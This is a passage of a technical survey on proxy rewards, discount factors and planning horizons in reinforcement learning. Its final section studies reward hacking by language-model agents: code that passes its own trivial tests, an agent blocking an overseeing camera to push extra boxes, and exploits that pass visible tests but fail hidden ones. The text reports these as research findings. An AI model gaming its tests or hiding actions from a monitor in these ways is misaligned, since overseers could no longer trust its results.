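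The researchers tested the early-stopping rule on grids, cliffs, trees and random MDPs, with discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99. Without the rule, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented every fall, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10% in random MDPs to 44% on cliffs. Among the cases with a fall, a loose straight-line fit suggests that stopping early was better than continuing only when the fall would have exceeded about a fifth of the gap between the worst and best policies.

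A separate test varied γ evenly between 0 and 1 and found slightly larger falls at higher γ, but γ explained only about 1% of the variation. This is weak evidence about long horizons because nine-tenths of the agents would have a horizon below 10, and the researchers scaled returns to lie between 0 and 1, which removes the accumulation of error. The test also used random transitions, so states were rarely many steps apart.

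The paper's limit on how much the rule can lose also depends on the horizon. For rewards scaled to length 1, the limit is the width of the solid minus a term for the distance already covered, and the width can be as large as 2/(1 − γ). The angle θ depends on γ as well. In the example with the distant state, the agent's only choice is whether to leave, so the angle is 0° below a horizon of 29 and 180° above it. A designer who measured θ at a short horizon and then trained with a long one would never stop training.

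In the forum discussion, one of the paper's authors accepted part of Wentworth's objection. The angle in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* weights all states and actions equally, but proxies often look close to the goal only on the states that some familiar policy visits. Assuming a small angle therefore means assuming that the proxy generalises. Another commenter replied that equal weights have the opposite fault, because two rewards could agree on a vast number of improbable states and differ on the few likely ones.

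A third commenter suspected that the rule would stop too early to be useful. In a Mario game, an agent being trained to move right becomes more likely to fall into a pit early in training, so the rule might have to allow for a true reward that favours falling into pits. A reply pointed out that the limit on the angle can exclude such a reward. How to obtain the limit in practice is still an open question.

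### Pessimism about what the data don't show

The average-error bound includes the agent's coverage ratio only because the proxy may overestimate the reward for what the agent does. Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty b(s, a) from the proxy that is at least as large as the error everywhere. The penalised proxy then never overvalues a policy. It undervalues the best policy by at most 2h times the average of b over that policy's visits, so regret is at most this amount. The data need to cover only the best policy well, because b needs to be small only for the state-action pairs that policy visits.

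Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, often uses penalties of this kind. Some methods make b proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the state and action appear in the data. Such a penalty allows for small samples but not for systematic mistakes. If b is exactly 1/√n and the distant state appears six times, its penalised reward is about 0.59. An agent with a horizon of 100 then stays where it is, because the detour would average 0.48 per step, but an agent with a horizon of 1,000 leaves, because its average would be 0.58. If the state appears a hundred times and its reward is overrated every time, both agents leave.

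In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that pessimistic agents can do well even when the recorded rewards are useless. They trained about 16,000 agents on standard robotics data after setting the true rewards to zero, replacing them with random numbers or reversing their sign. On data from a hopping robot, these agents often did better than the policy that produced the data, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true reward.

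Pessimism gives the agent an incentive to stay within the recorded behaviour for as long as it can, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. In the hopper data, recordings stop when the robot falls, so long recordings show good hopping, and an agent that stays within the recorded behaviour also avoids falling. In a small grid example, an agent reached a key and avoided lava under all three wrong rewards, while a program that only imitated the data failed.

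The effect disappears when survival and success are unrelated. All the recordings of a running robot called halfcheetah last 1,000 steps, whether it runs well or badly, and agents trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the data. Varied data can also make an agent do worse, because they give it more ways to survive. Covering more behaviour improves the coverage ratio, but the coverage bound assumes that the recorded rewards are right on average. When the rewards are wrong everywhere, wider coverage only gives the agent more freedom to pursue them.

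A long horizon helps here, since an agent has to foresee that its present course will take it outside the data. Suppose a wrong reward gives 5 immediately for starting on a path that leaves the data after 20 steps, and a pessimistic reward of −1 applies to every step after that. The discounted penalty totals 1.2 at γ = 0.9, so the agent takes the path, but at γ = 0.99 it totals 82 and the agent avoids it.

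Li and colleagues make the same point about robot-arm tasks in which failed attempts ran for 500 steps while successful ones ended early. Random or reversed rewards were never negative, so the longer, failed attempts had higher total rewards in the recordings. An agent would prefer success only if it was pessimistic enough and planned far enough ahead to count what would follow the end of a failed attempt's recording. This explains why pessimism needs a long horizon, but it doesn't establish that robustness to wrong rewards keeps improving as γ rises.

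### Repairing the proxy with feedback

If an agent seeks out the states that the proxy overrates, a designer can use the agent to find them. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train an agent on the proxy and ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. They use these comparisons to learn a correction to add to the proxy, then repeat the process.

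The comparisons alone don't determine the correction, because if people prefer the reference policy's behaviour, the program could either raise the reward for that behaviour or lower it for the agent's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two terms that favour the second option. One keeps the correction near zero wherever the proxy already agrees with the comparison, and the other keeps it near zero on the preferred behaviour. The result resembles the training loop that Langlois sketched, but uses comparisons instead of demonstrations with known rewards.

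In the example with the distant state, one round could be enough. The agent goes to the distant state, people prefer the reference agent that stayed, and the program lowers the reward there. Random checks would need 10,000 samples on average to find the state. But if many states are overrated, the agent may move on to the next one after each repair. Repairing the reward at one horizon also leaves states untested if they become worth reaching only at a longer horizon.

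The team tested the method on the same four simulated tasks as Laidlaw and colleagues. Within the available number of comparisons, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, even when the reference policy was random. The team simulated the comparisons using the true reward and did only three runs per task. In the traffic task, the method's advantage over some alternatives was not statistically significant at any stage.

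The theory covers a variant with additional exploration and assumes that a plan's true return is a weighted sum of known features. When the transition probabilities are unknown, the largest term in its bound on total regret over T rounds grows with √T and with the square of the episode length, so doubling the episode length quadruples that term. The version in the experiments has a different guarantee. Once its policy stops changing, the agent does at least as well as the reference policy, provided that people's judgements are free of noise and reflect how far each course of action falls short of the best.

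In the traffic and lockdown tasks, agents trained for longer on the repaired rewards without getting worse, but in the insulin task, where an episode lasts 5,760 steps, longer training eventually made them worse.

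## Planning with a shorter horizon than the one that matters

The overrated state twenty steps away did no harm to agents with a horizon below 29, because they gave too little weight to rewards that far off. A designer who distrusts a proxy could therefore deliberately make the agent plan with a smaller discount factor than the one that matters. Jiang and colleagues distinguish the evaluation discount γₑ, which is part of the problem and determines how good a policy really is, from the planning discount γ, which the designer can choose freely. The corresponding horizons are hₑ and h. The workshop's owner might care about the next hundred days (γₑ = 0.99) and still tell the operator to plan as if only about ten mattered (γ = 0.9).

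### A bound in two parts

Regret is now the difference in value between the best policy under the true reward at γₑ and the best policy under the proxy at γ. Both values use the true reward at γₑ. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and Rmax.

Raising the discount from γ to γₑ increases the weight on step t from γᵗ to γₑᵗ. The increases add up to hₑ − h, so the value of any fixed policy rises by between 0 and (hₑ − h)Rmax. The regret bound then takes three steps:

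1. Shorten the horizon for the best policy π*. Its value falls by at most (hₑ − h)Rmax.
2. At the planning discount, the agent's policy π̂ is worth at most 2εh less than π*, by the basic bound.
3. Lengthen the horizon again for π̂. Its value can't fall, because no reward is negative.

Together these give

regret ≤ 2εh + (hₑ − h)Rmax.

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) prove the same bound in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The first term is the loss from using the wrong reward, and the second, the truncation term, is the loss from ignoring later rewards.

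Each step cut from the planning horizon lowers the first term by 2ε and raises the second by Rmax. With ε = 0.01, Rmax = 1 and an evaluation horizon of 100, the bound is 2 if the agent plans with the full horizon, about 3 with a horizon of 99 and 51 with a horizon of 50. Whenever ε is below Rmax/2, the bound is lowest at the full horizon. For a larger ε, the bound falls as h shrinks, but it never drops below hₑRmax, which is the most that any policy can earn. So this worst-case argument gives no reason to shorten the horizon.

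An agent with exactly the right reward can still lose most of what the truncation term allows. Suppose it chooses between two jobs. The first gives a reward of 1 per step for 35 steps and nothing afterwards, and the second gives nothing for 35 steps and then 1 per step forever. With a planning horizon of 50, the first job looks slightly better, at 25.3 against 24.7. At an evaluation horizon of 100, the first is worth 29.7 and the second 70.3, so the agent loses about 41 by choosing the first. The truncation term allows a loss of up to 50.

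### Errors about what happens next

Shorter horizons look much better when the agent is wrong about the transition probabilities instead of the reward. The total transition error ε_T is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and modelled probabilities of each next state, taken at the state and action where that sum is largest. If a fast day breaks the workshop's machine with probability 0.1 and the operator believes the probability is 0.105, the probabilities of "broken" and "working" are each off by 0.005, so ε_T = 0.01.

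A standard result called the simulation lemma limits the damage. Lobel and Parr, in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, set out the usual argument, which is short. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, follow one policy in both the true environment and the model, and let D be the largest difference between its two values from any state. There are three sources of difference:

- the first reward is off by at most ε;
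- the model puts at most ε_T/2 of the probability on the wrong next states, and since two states differ in value by at most h, this adds at most γε_T h/2;
- from the next state onwards the values differ by at most D again, which counts as γD.

So D ≤ ε + γε_T h/2 + γD, and solving for D gives

D ≤ εh + γε_T h²/2.

The reward error is multiplied by h and the transition error by h², because a wrong reward affects only one step, while a wrong transition puts the agent in the wrong state and can make the predicted rewards wrong at every step after it.

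As with rewards, the regret is at most twice the error in a policy's value. For an agent with the right reward and a wrong model, the two-part bound becomes

regret ≤ γε_T h² + (hₑ − h).

With ε_T = 0.01, increasing the planning horizon h by one step adds about 0.02h to the first term of the bound and subtracts 1 from the second. The bound is therefore lowest near h = 50 whenever the evaluation horizon is longer than 50. For an evaluation horizon of 100, the bound is 74.5 if the agent plans with h = 50 and 99 if it plans with the full horizon.

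A guarantee of losing no more than 74.5 out of a possible 100 is weak, and the simple lemma exaggerates the advantage of shortening. Lobel and Parr point out that the recursion lets the model misplace a fresh ε_T/2 of the probability at every step, which soon adds up to more than all of it. They track the overlap between the true and modelled distributions over states instead. After t steps the overlap is still at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. This gives

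D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)),

and no smaller bound is possible. In their example, the true environment has a reward of 1 at every step forever, while in the model the agent drops into a worthless state with probability ε_T/2 at each step. The model's error acts like an extra chance that the process ends.

The table compares the two versions for ε_T = 0.01 and an exact reward:

| Effective horizon h | Simple lemma | Tight version | Largest possible value |
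|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 10 |
| 50 | 12.3 | 9.8 | 50 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 | 1,000 |

The growth is close to quadratic while the error is small, and it levels off once the model can no longer predict the state. If we double the tight version of the bound and add the truncation term, the best planning horizon rises from about 50 to about 83. At an evaluation horizon of 100, shortening the planning horizon then lowers the bound only from 66.2 to 65.3.

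Tasks with a fixed length behave in the same way. Zhu and colleagues prove that over H undiscounted steps the error in a policy's value is at most

Hε + ½H(H − 1) × p × Rmax,

where p is the probability placed on wrong next states, or half of ε_T. The factor ½H(H − 1) is the number of ways to pair a transition with a later reward that it could spoil. Adding ε to every reward meets the first term exactly. For the second, they use a chain of states that has no reward at the first step and the full reward at every later one, and a model in which the agent falls into a worthless state with probability p at each transition. With H = 100, p = 0.005 and Rmax = 1, the second term is 24.8 and the actual error is 21.2. The ratio approaches 1 as p shrinks.

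Zhu and colleagues also show that the size of a transition error can be a poor predictor of its effect. A tiny error can reverse the ranking of two actions with nearly equal values. A model that puts all its probability on the wrong states can still give every policy the correct value, for instance if the wrong states have the same values as the right ones.

### Why a shorter horizon can still help

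The two-part bound adds the worst reward error to the worst truncation loss, and in many problems the truncation loss is much smaller than its bound. A 2016 result by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, which Lefebvre and Durand build on, takes account of the environment. It uses two numbers. One is κ, the largest difference in value between two states when the agent follows the best policy for the planning discount. The other is d, the largest share of probability that a change of action can move from some next states to others. The truncation loss is at most

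dκ(γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γₑ(1 − d))].

If actions don't affect the next state, d is 0 and an agent that ignores the future altogether loses nothing.

In the workshop, running fast instead of slowly changes the chance of a breakdown by 0.1, so d = 0.1. At γ = 0.9 a working machine is worth 8 and a broken one 5.2, so κ = 2.8. If the owner's evaluation discount is 0.99, this formula limits the truncation loss to 23. The plain truncation term is 270, because rewards have a range of 3 and the horizons differ by 90. The actual loss is zero, since running slowly is best at both discounts.

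A shorter horizon can prevent a real loss when truncation does little harm. In the earlier example, a prize of 1 lies ten steps away and the agent gets a false credit of 0.02 for each step it waits. The agent goes for the prize only at horizons from about 5 to 38 (γ from about 0.79 to 0.974). The regrets below use an evaluation discount of 0.99, at which the prize is worth 0.904 from the start.

| Planning horizon | γ | Proxy value of the prize | Proxy value of waiting | What the agent does | Regret |
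|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.08 | Waits | 0.904 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.2 | Goes | 0 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.4 | Goes | 0 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 1 | Waits | 0.904 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.904 | 2 | Waits | 0.904 |

The two-part bound ranks these planning horizons in the wrong order. It is 4 for a planning horizon of 100 and 80.8 for a planning horizon of 20, and almost all of the 80.8 comes from truncation. But truncation causes no loss here. Under the true reward, an agent would go for the prize at any γ above 0, because nothing else is worth having.

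An agent n steps from a prize still pursues it if the mistaken reward for waiting is less than γⁿ(1 − γ) of the prize per step. This threshold is highest at a planning horizon of n + 1. For the prize ten steps away, it is 0.035 at a horizon of 11 and 0.009 at a horizon of 100, so the agent can tolerate an error almost four times as large at the shorter horizon.

The improvement is limited because the best tolerance is only about 0.37/(n + 1), which shrinks as the prize gets further away. With a credit of 0.02, no planning horizon makes the agent go for a prize more than 17 steps away. The designer also has to know roughly how many steps away the true rewards are. That is plausible for some tasks, and it requires less knowledge than locating the proxy's error, which would let the designer delete the credit for waiting.

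Shortening the horizon does not help with every error. The operator with the wrong repair bill runs the machine fast at every discount. With the correct bill, an operator whose horizon is below 3.5 days also runs it fast, so too short a horizon can cause the same behaviour as the wrong bill.

Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, give a similar example with a correct reward. An agent crossing a grid receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, but only −0.5 per step in a puddle in the middle. With γ below about 0.7, the agent stays in the puddle and its total reward is −11, compared with a best possible total of −6.5. They also trained agents to control a simulated hopping robot with discounts from 0.9 to 1 and judged them on undiscounted reward. Performance was best around 0.99. They attribute the worse performance at lower discounts to short-sightedness, and at higher discounts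 to noise that makes learning unstable. The reward was correct throughout, so the drop at long horizons isn't evidence about misspecification.

They propose keeping the short horizon and learning a substitute reward that compensates for it. They prove that such a reward exists for any γ above 0 if it can depend on the time step. The simplest divides the original reward at step t by γᵗ, which cancels the discounting. But if the original reward were a faulty proxy, this would also restore the full weight of its later errors.

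### Experiments with estimated models

Most published tests of shorter planning horizons concern agents with too little data, not agents with a systematically wrong reward. Jiang and colleagues explain that a shorter horizon helps by reducing overfitting, in which a learner mistakes accidents of its sample for real patterns. A planner chooses among all the policies that could turn out to be best, and a shorter horizon leaves fewer of them, so the planner is less likely to choose badly when its sample is small.

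The candidates are the policies that would be optimal for some choice of transition probabilities, with the reward held fixed. At γ = 0 there is only one, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state (assuming no ties). Raising γ adds candidates and never removes any. With ten states, two actions and γ near 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies are candidates.

The proof that none disappear uses a slowed-down environment. If a policy is best at γ = 0.9 in some environment, we can slow that environment by making the state stay the same with probability 10/11 at each step. All policies then rank in the same order at γ = 0.99 in the slowed environment as they do at γ = 0.9 in the original, so the same policy is best.

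Their first bound covers an agent that knows the reward exactly and estimates the transitions from n samples of each state and action. With probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ (hₑ − h)Rmax + 2Rmax h² √[ln(2 × states × actions × candidates/δ)/(2n)].

The first term is the truncation term again. The second grows with the horizon through both h² and the number of candidates, but in small problems most of the growth comes from the simulation lemma's h² factor. With ten states, two actions and 95% confidence, going from 1 candidate to all 1,024 multiplies the second term by only 1.4, while going from a horizon of 1 to 100 multiplies h² by 10,000.

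The main experiment used 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, and judged policies at γₑ = 0.99. For each MDP, both the rewards and the transitions were estimated from 1,000 data sets of each size, from 5 to 50 short paths of random actions. As the planning discount increased, loss typically fell and then rose. The best discount rose with the amount of data, but even with 50 paths its average stayed below about 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps.

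This experiment is limited evidence about proxies for two reasons. First, the reward error came from random noise around the true averages, so more data would have removed it, and the experiment didn't vary it separately from the transition error. Second, each action led at random to one of five states out of ten, so the effects of a choice faded within a few steps and ignoring the distant future did little harm. A three-step horizon wouldn't work in a task where the agent has to walk ten steps to reach a reward.

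Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in a planner with a perfect simulator but limited computing time. The planner played a game of collecting rock samples on a 7 by 8 map, and chose each move by sampling 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures. An intermediate search depth always scored highest, and the best depth increased with the number of sampled futures. The reward was exact, and the only error came from sampling.

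Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, explain more precisely what a smaller discount does to a learning program. They study temporal-difference learning, which repeatedly moves the estimated value of a state towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Lowering the discount from γₑ to γ produces exactly the same sequence of estimates as keeping γₑ and adding a penalty of

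[(γₑ − γ)/(2γ)] × (estimated value)²,

once the rewards and the step size are rescaled by fixed factors. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the penalty is 0.05 times the squared value. A penalty like this is a standard regulariser: it pulls estimates towards zero, so chance errors have less effect.

They tested this on 1,000 random problems on a 4 by 4 grid, where a program estimated the values of a policy that moved at random. A smaller discount improved the estimates considerably when data were scarce. An ordinary penalty on the size of the estimates worked about as well, so the benefit isn't specific to shortening the horizon. Both methods helped more when the data covered the states evenly and when the starting state influenced later states for a long time. Again, all the error came from limited samples. If every sample included the same false credit for waiting, the penalty would shrink the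 estimates for both waiting and the prize without removing that credit.

Lefebvre and Durand also study model error, and reward error affects their bound differently from transition error. One term in the bound is the loss from model error at the planning discount, multiplied by hₑ/h. When only the reward is wrong, the basic bound limits that loss to 2εh, so the term becomes 2εhₑ whatever the planning horizon, and the other terms can only add to it. When the transitions are wrong, the loss grows with h² and the term with h × hₑ, so a shorter horizon still lowers the term.

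They extend the analysis to agents that can't observe the full state and act on a summary of past observations. They conclude that a shorter horizon may be especially useful for such agents. These agents have trouble determining their current state and predicting what will happen next, but the reward is again correct.

### When the reward itself is learned

Xu and colleagues come closest to the question of a doubtful reward. They study inverse reinforcement learning from an expert's choices, with known transitions, so all the error comes from the reward. Their main theorem starts from the two-part bound and replaces ε with a limit that depends on the number N of expert choices in the data:

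ε ≤ h × Rmax × √[ln(states × candidates/δ)/(2N)].

Here the reward error itself grows with the planning horizon. Substituting this error into the bound makes the first part grow at least as fast as h², so an intermediate horizon can be best, as with transition error.

The proof has a gap, though. Xu and colleagues count every policy that is optimal for some allowed reward, and claim that the number rises from one at γ = 0 to nearly all policies as γ approaches 1. But for any policy, the reward that gives 1 for the action it chooses in each state and 0 for every other action is allowed, and makes that policy optimal at every γ. The count therefore always includes every policy and can't grow. Jiang and colleagues had warned about this problem, and kept the reward fixed in their own count.

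The other factor of h is also doubtful. It comes from a limit on the size of a single reward error, which the final derivation sets at Rmax/(1 − γ). But the theorem it relies on gives Rmax/(1 − γₑ), where γₑ is the evaluation discount. With the theorem's limit and a fixed number of candidates, ε no longer depends on the planning horizon. The bound is then lowest at the full horizon whenever it is informative, as it is for a fixed proxy.

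The experiments don't depend on the proof. Xu and colleagues adapted two standard inference methods and tested them on four kinds of grid problem with an evaluation discount of 0.99. In two, on grids of 100 and 225 squares, a few goal squares held all the reward, and in the other two, the reward depended on nearby objects. For each amount of expert data, they tried a range of discounts, using each one both to infer a reward and to plan with it, and counted the states where the resulting policy differed from the expert's. The discount that produced the fewest differences was below 0.99 for both methods at every amount of data.

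This is evidence that a shorter horizon can help when the reward is uncertain, but it doesn't test a fixed proxy, because changing the discount changed both the inferred reward and the planning. The results don't show which change made the difference. Counting wrong actions also gives harmless and disastrous mistakes the same weight. In the summary for one of the methods, the best discount first fell sharply and then rose gradually as the data increased, whereas the theory predicts that it only rises.

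Xu and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both choose the planning discount by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data and checking on the rest, but their checks differ. Jiang and colleagues score each policy by the rewards in the held-out data, at the evaluation discount. This check can't detect a systematic mistake in the proxy if those rewards contain the same mistake. In the prize example, a designer who scored each planning discount by the proxy's total at γₑ = 0.99 would choose the full horizon, because waiting scores 2 and the prize scores 0.904. Xu and colleagues compare the policy with what the expert did in the held-out data. If the expert walked to the prize, the designer could see that waiting was wrong and choose a planning horizon between 5 and 38.

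## AI agents trained over long tasks on proxy rewards

A language model becomes an agent when a developer lets it use tools. It writes a command, reads the result and writes the next command, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, using an automatic score, such as the share of tests their code passes, as a proxy for what the user wants.

### One reward at the end

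Often the agent is rewarded only for the final outcome. *AttnSR* (2026) notes that this gives the agent little direct guidance about individual steps. *h1* (2025) models long tasks with this kind of reward, using a checking program that returns 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a final reward that arrives after 1,000 steps has a weight of only 0.00004. The reward in the *h1* model is the same at any length, which amounts to setting γ = 1. The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is then infinite, so the number of steps in the episode, H, takes its place.

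How much the agent can lose depends on where the errors are. If there is a reward at every step and each can be wrong by ε, the regret is at most 2Hε, as before. If the only reward comes at the end, the same proof shows that the regret is at most 2ε for a task of any length, because each policy collects just one reward.

A designer can also have an overseer score each action by how much it will help in the long run, and train the agent to maximise only the score of its next action. Suppose each score is within η of the action's true long-run value. The action the agent picks then has a true long-run value within 2η of the best, so the agent loses at most 2η per step and 2Hη over H steps. With a discount factor γ, the total loss is at most 2η/(1 − γ), which is Singh and Yee's bound.

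| Training signal | Largest regret | With an error of 0.01 over 10 steps | With an error of 0.01 over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward at every step, maximised over the whole task | 2Hε | 0.2 | 20 |
| One reward at the end | 2ε | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Approval of each action, maximised one step at a time | 2Hη | 0.2 | 20 |

The last row requires more accuracy than it appears to, because η is an error in long-run value. If the total reward for a 1,000-step task is at most 1, the limit is informative only when η is below 0.0005. An overseer who can't see that an action lowers the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points could let the agent lose that much at every step.

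The constant limit in the second row doesn't make long tasks safe either. If the agent can fool the checker completely, ε is 1 and the limit is useless at any length. Longer tasks give the agent more ways to reach an outcome the checker gets wrong, and can also make honest work less likely to succeed.

Suppose an agent gets each honest step right with probability 0.99 and needs all of them to be right. It can also try an exploit that fools the checker 20% of the time. Honest work succeeds 61% of the time on a task of 50 steps, but only 20% of the time on a task of 160 steps. On anything longer, an agent that maximises its expected score prefers the exploit. The regret jumps from 0 to about 0.2 at the switch and then shrinks, to 0.05 at 300 steps, because honest work would have earned less and less anyway. (It would be larger if a false pass hurt the user more than an honest failure.)

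Some developers add rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning. *AttnSR* calculates them from the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each earlier piece of text affects the next one. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, this raised a small model's success rate from 91.2% to 97.1%. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, argues that frequent rewards can keep intermediate reasoning in line with the final goal, but warns that every added reward gives the agent something new to exploit. The warning fits the table, since errors in the extra rewards add up over the steps unless the rewards cancel, as they do in potential shaping.

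### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which trains an agent on approval of single actions. They define reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action is enough, such as telling users what they want to hear. The multi-step kind needs at least two steps that work together and would not be enough separately. MONA is meant to prevent only the multi-step kind.

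An ordinary agent chooses the action that maximises its immediate reward plus the expected sum of later rewards. A MONA agent maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. This is planning with γ = 0, but the approval term replaces the future that such a short horizon would otherwise ignore.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval rᴬ is exactly the value of acting optimally from the next state onwards. They also prove that if rᴬ is exactly the value of letting some expert take over, the agent does at least as well as the expert. If rᴬ differs from this second value by up to η, the agent falls short of the expert by at most 2Hη, by the argument behind the table.

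Maximising approval one step at a time also avoids treating means as ends. In the three-state example, the learned reward was an estimate of value, about 18.6 at the instrumental goal and 19.8 at the terminal goal. A far-sighted agent maximising this reward gets stuck at the instrumental goal, but an agent that looks only at the next state moves on to the terminal goal, because 19.8 is higher.

Theorem 3.1 in the paper describes the incentives that the short horizon removes. It uses a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from each action to the states and rewards it affects. An agent has a control incentive on a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to something it is trained to maximise. These paths pass through every later state and reward for an ordinary agent, but only through the state its action produces, the immediate reward and the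 approval for a MONA agent. A MONA agent therefore gains nothing by preparing an exploit for a later step, although it can still gain by misleading the overseer.

### The test-writing experiment

In an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote the code. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a penalty for length. The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation and ran each method ten times. They told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.

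After about 500 training updates, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting, its test used a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later it switched to code that returned a constant. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent was trained with the same rewards, except that the score for the code didn't affect how it learned to write tests. It wrote better code, despite earning a lower measured reward.

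The ordinary agent also had a separate reward for its tests, so rewarding intermediate steps did not prevent the exploit. But two features of the design affect how far the result generalises. The length penalty was usually between 0.2 and 1, as much as the agent could earn by passing its tests, which made very short code unusually attractive. The test score also ignored coverage, so the MONA agent had no reason to prefer varied tests to trivial ones. It presumably kept writing varied tests because it had learned to before this training.

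In another two-step task, MONA stopped an agent from passing forbidden information from the first step to the second, but the exploit returned when approval depended on simulated outcomes.

### Blocking the camera

For longer tasks the team used a 4 by 4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent receives 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, for at most 50 steps. The designer wants only one box in the hole, and the episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. But the agent can push one box in front of the camera, blocking its view, and then push both boxes into the hole.

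The true reward for the second box is −1 and the proxy gives +1, so ε is 2. The general limit on the loss over 50 steps is 200, but the real loss is between 1 and 1.5, depending on how many extra steps the exploit takes, because the proxy can be wrong only once in an episode. Under the proxy, the second box would be worth up to 100 extra steps, and an episode lasts only 50, so an agent that plans over the whole episode blocks the camera whenever it can.

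Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of steps over which the agent maximised its reward (the optimisation horizon) from 1 to 50. They calculated approval from the value of the intended behaviour and added random noise to imitate an imperfect overseer. With exact approval, the one-step agent pushed in one box, as intended, but more agents blocked the camera as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, agents with very short horizons often failed at the task and needed a longer horizon to do well. Even with a lot of noise, agents at some horizons performed well without blocking the camera.

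This resembles the example of the prize ten steps away, where only a middle range of horizons worked. Here the upper limit depends on how long the exploit takes, so a designer who doesn't know what exploits exist can't calculate it. When the team changed the grid so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, agents could plan further ahead before they began to use the exploit.

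The team also trained neural networks on the camera task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the figures from their published data:

| Training | Exploited the camera | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

In a further test, the team started MONA training from a network that always blocked the camera. That network learned the intended behaviour about as quickly as a new one, so MONA can remove an exploit that an agent has already learned.

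Heath then replaced exact approval with a learned estimate, the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of hacking. The best such agent never exploited the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the poor result to too little training, as the agent had 1,536 training steps compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that can hardly do the task may also be unable to carry out the exploit, so this pilot is little evidence that learned approval is safe.

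### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent learns only long-term strategies that its overseer can recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in one game looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who scored moves by human judgement would have rejected it. In 2025 the team advised developers not to use MONA yet, because developers could still notice and correct reward hacking in the systems of the time.

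MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. In the test-writing task, the agent could still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. The designer has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, and this gets harder as agents become able to do more in one step.

A shorter horizon does not always produce safer or less capable behaviour. In one small decision problem from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to choose the path with the best return, 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead chooses one with a return of −91. An agent can also carry out the first half of an exploit for some immediate benefit, without planning the rest, and then need only a short horizon to finish it.

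How the overseer decides what to approve also matters. In the safest method Farquhar and colleagues describe, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves actions that would help them do it. This rules out any plan the overseer couldn't carry out. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the agent to finish and uses the actual result as the approval, which recreates ordinary training. The team usually favours a method near the safe end, in which the overseer estimates how useful an action will be without seeing its consequences.

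### Exploits and the length of the task

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how well tests reflect real success as programs get larger. It gave coding agents 30 programs to write, ranging from one that reads a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to the core of an operating system, at about 110,000 lines. The agents could run visible tests, each of which checked one feature. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as ordinary use would. The paper measures reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden one.

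All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000 lines. The fit was loose (R² = 0.21) because some small programs have features that interact in complicated ways and some large ones divide neatly into parts.

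This trend adds about 50 points from the smallest program to the largest, while program size grows more than seventyfold. This is much slower than the growth of 2Hε, which is proportional to H. But the gap can't exceed 100 points at any program size, so the comparison doesn't show whether errors accumulate.

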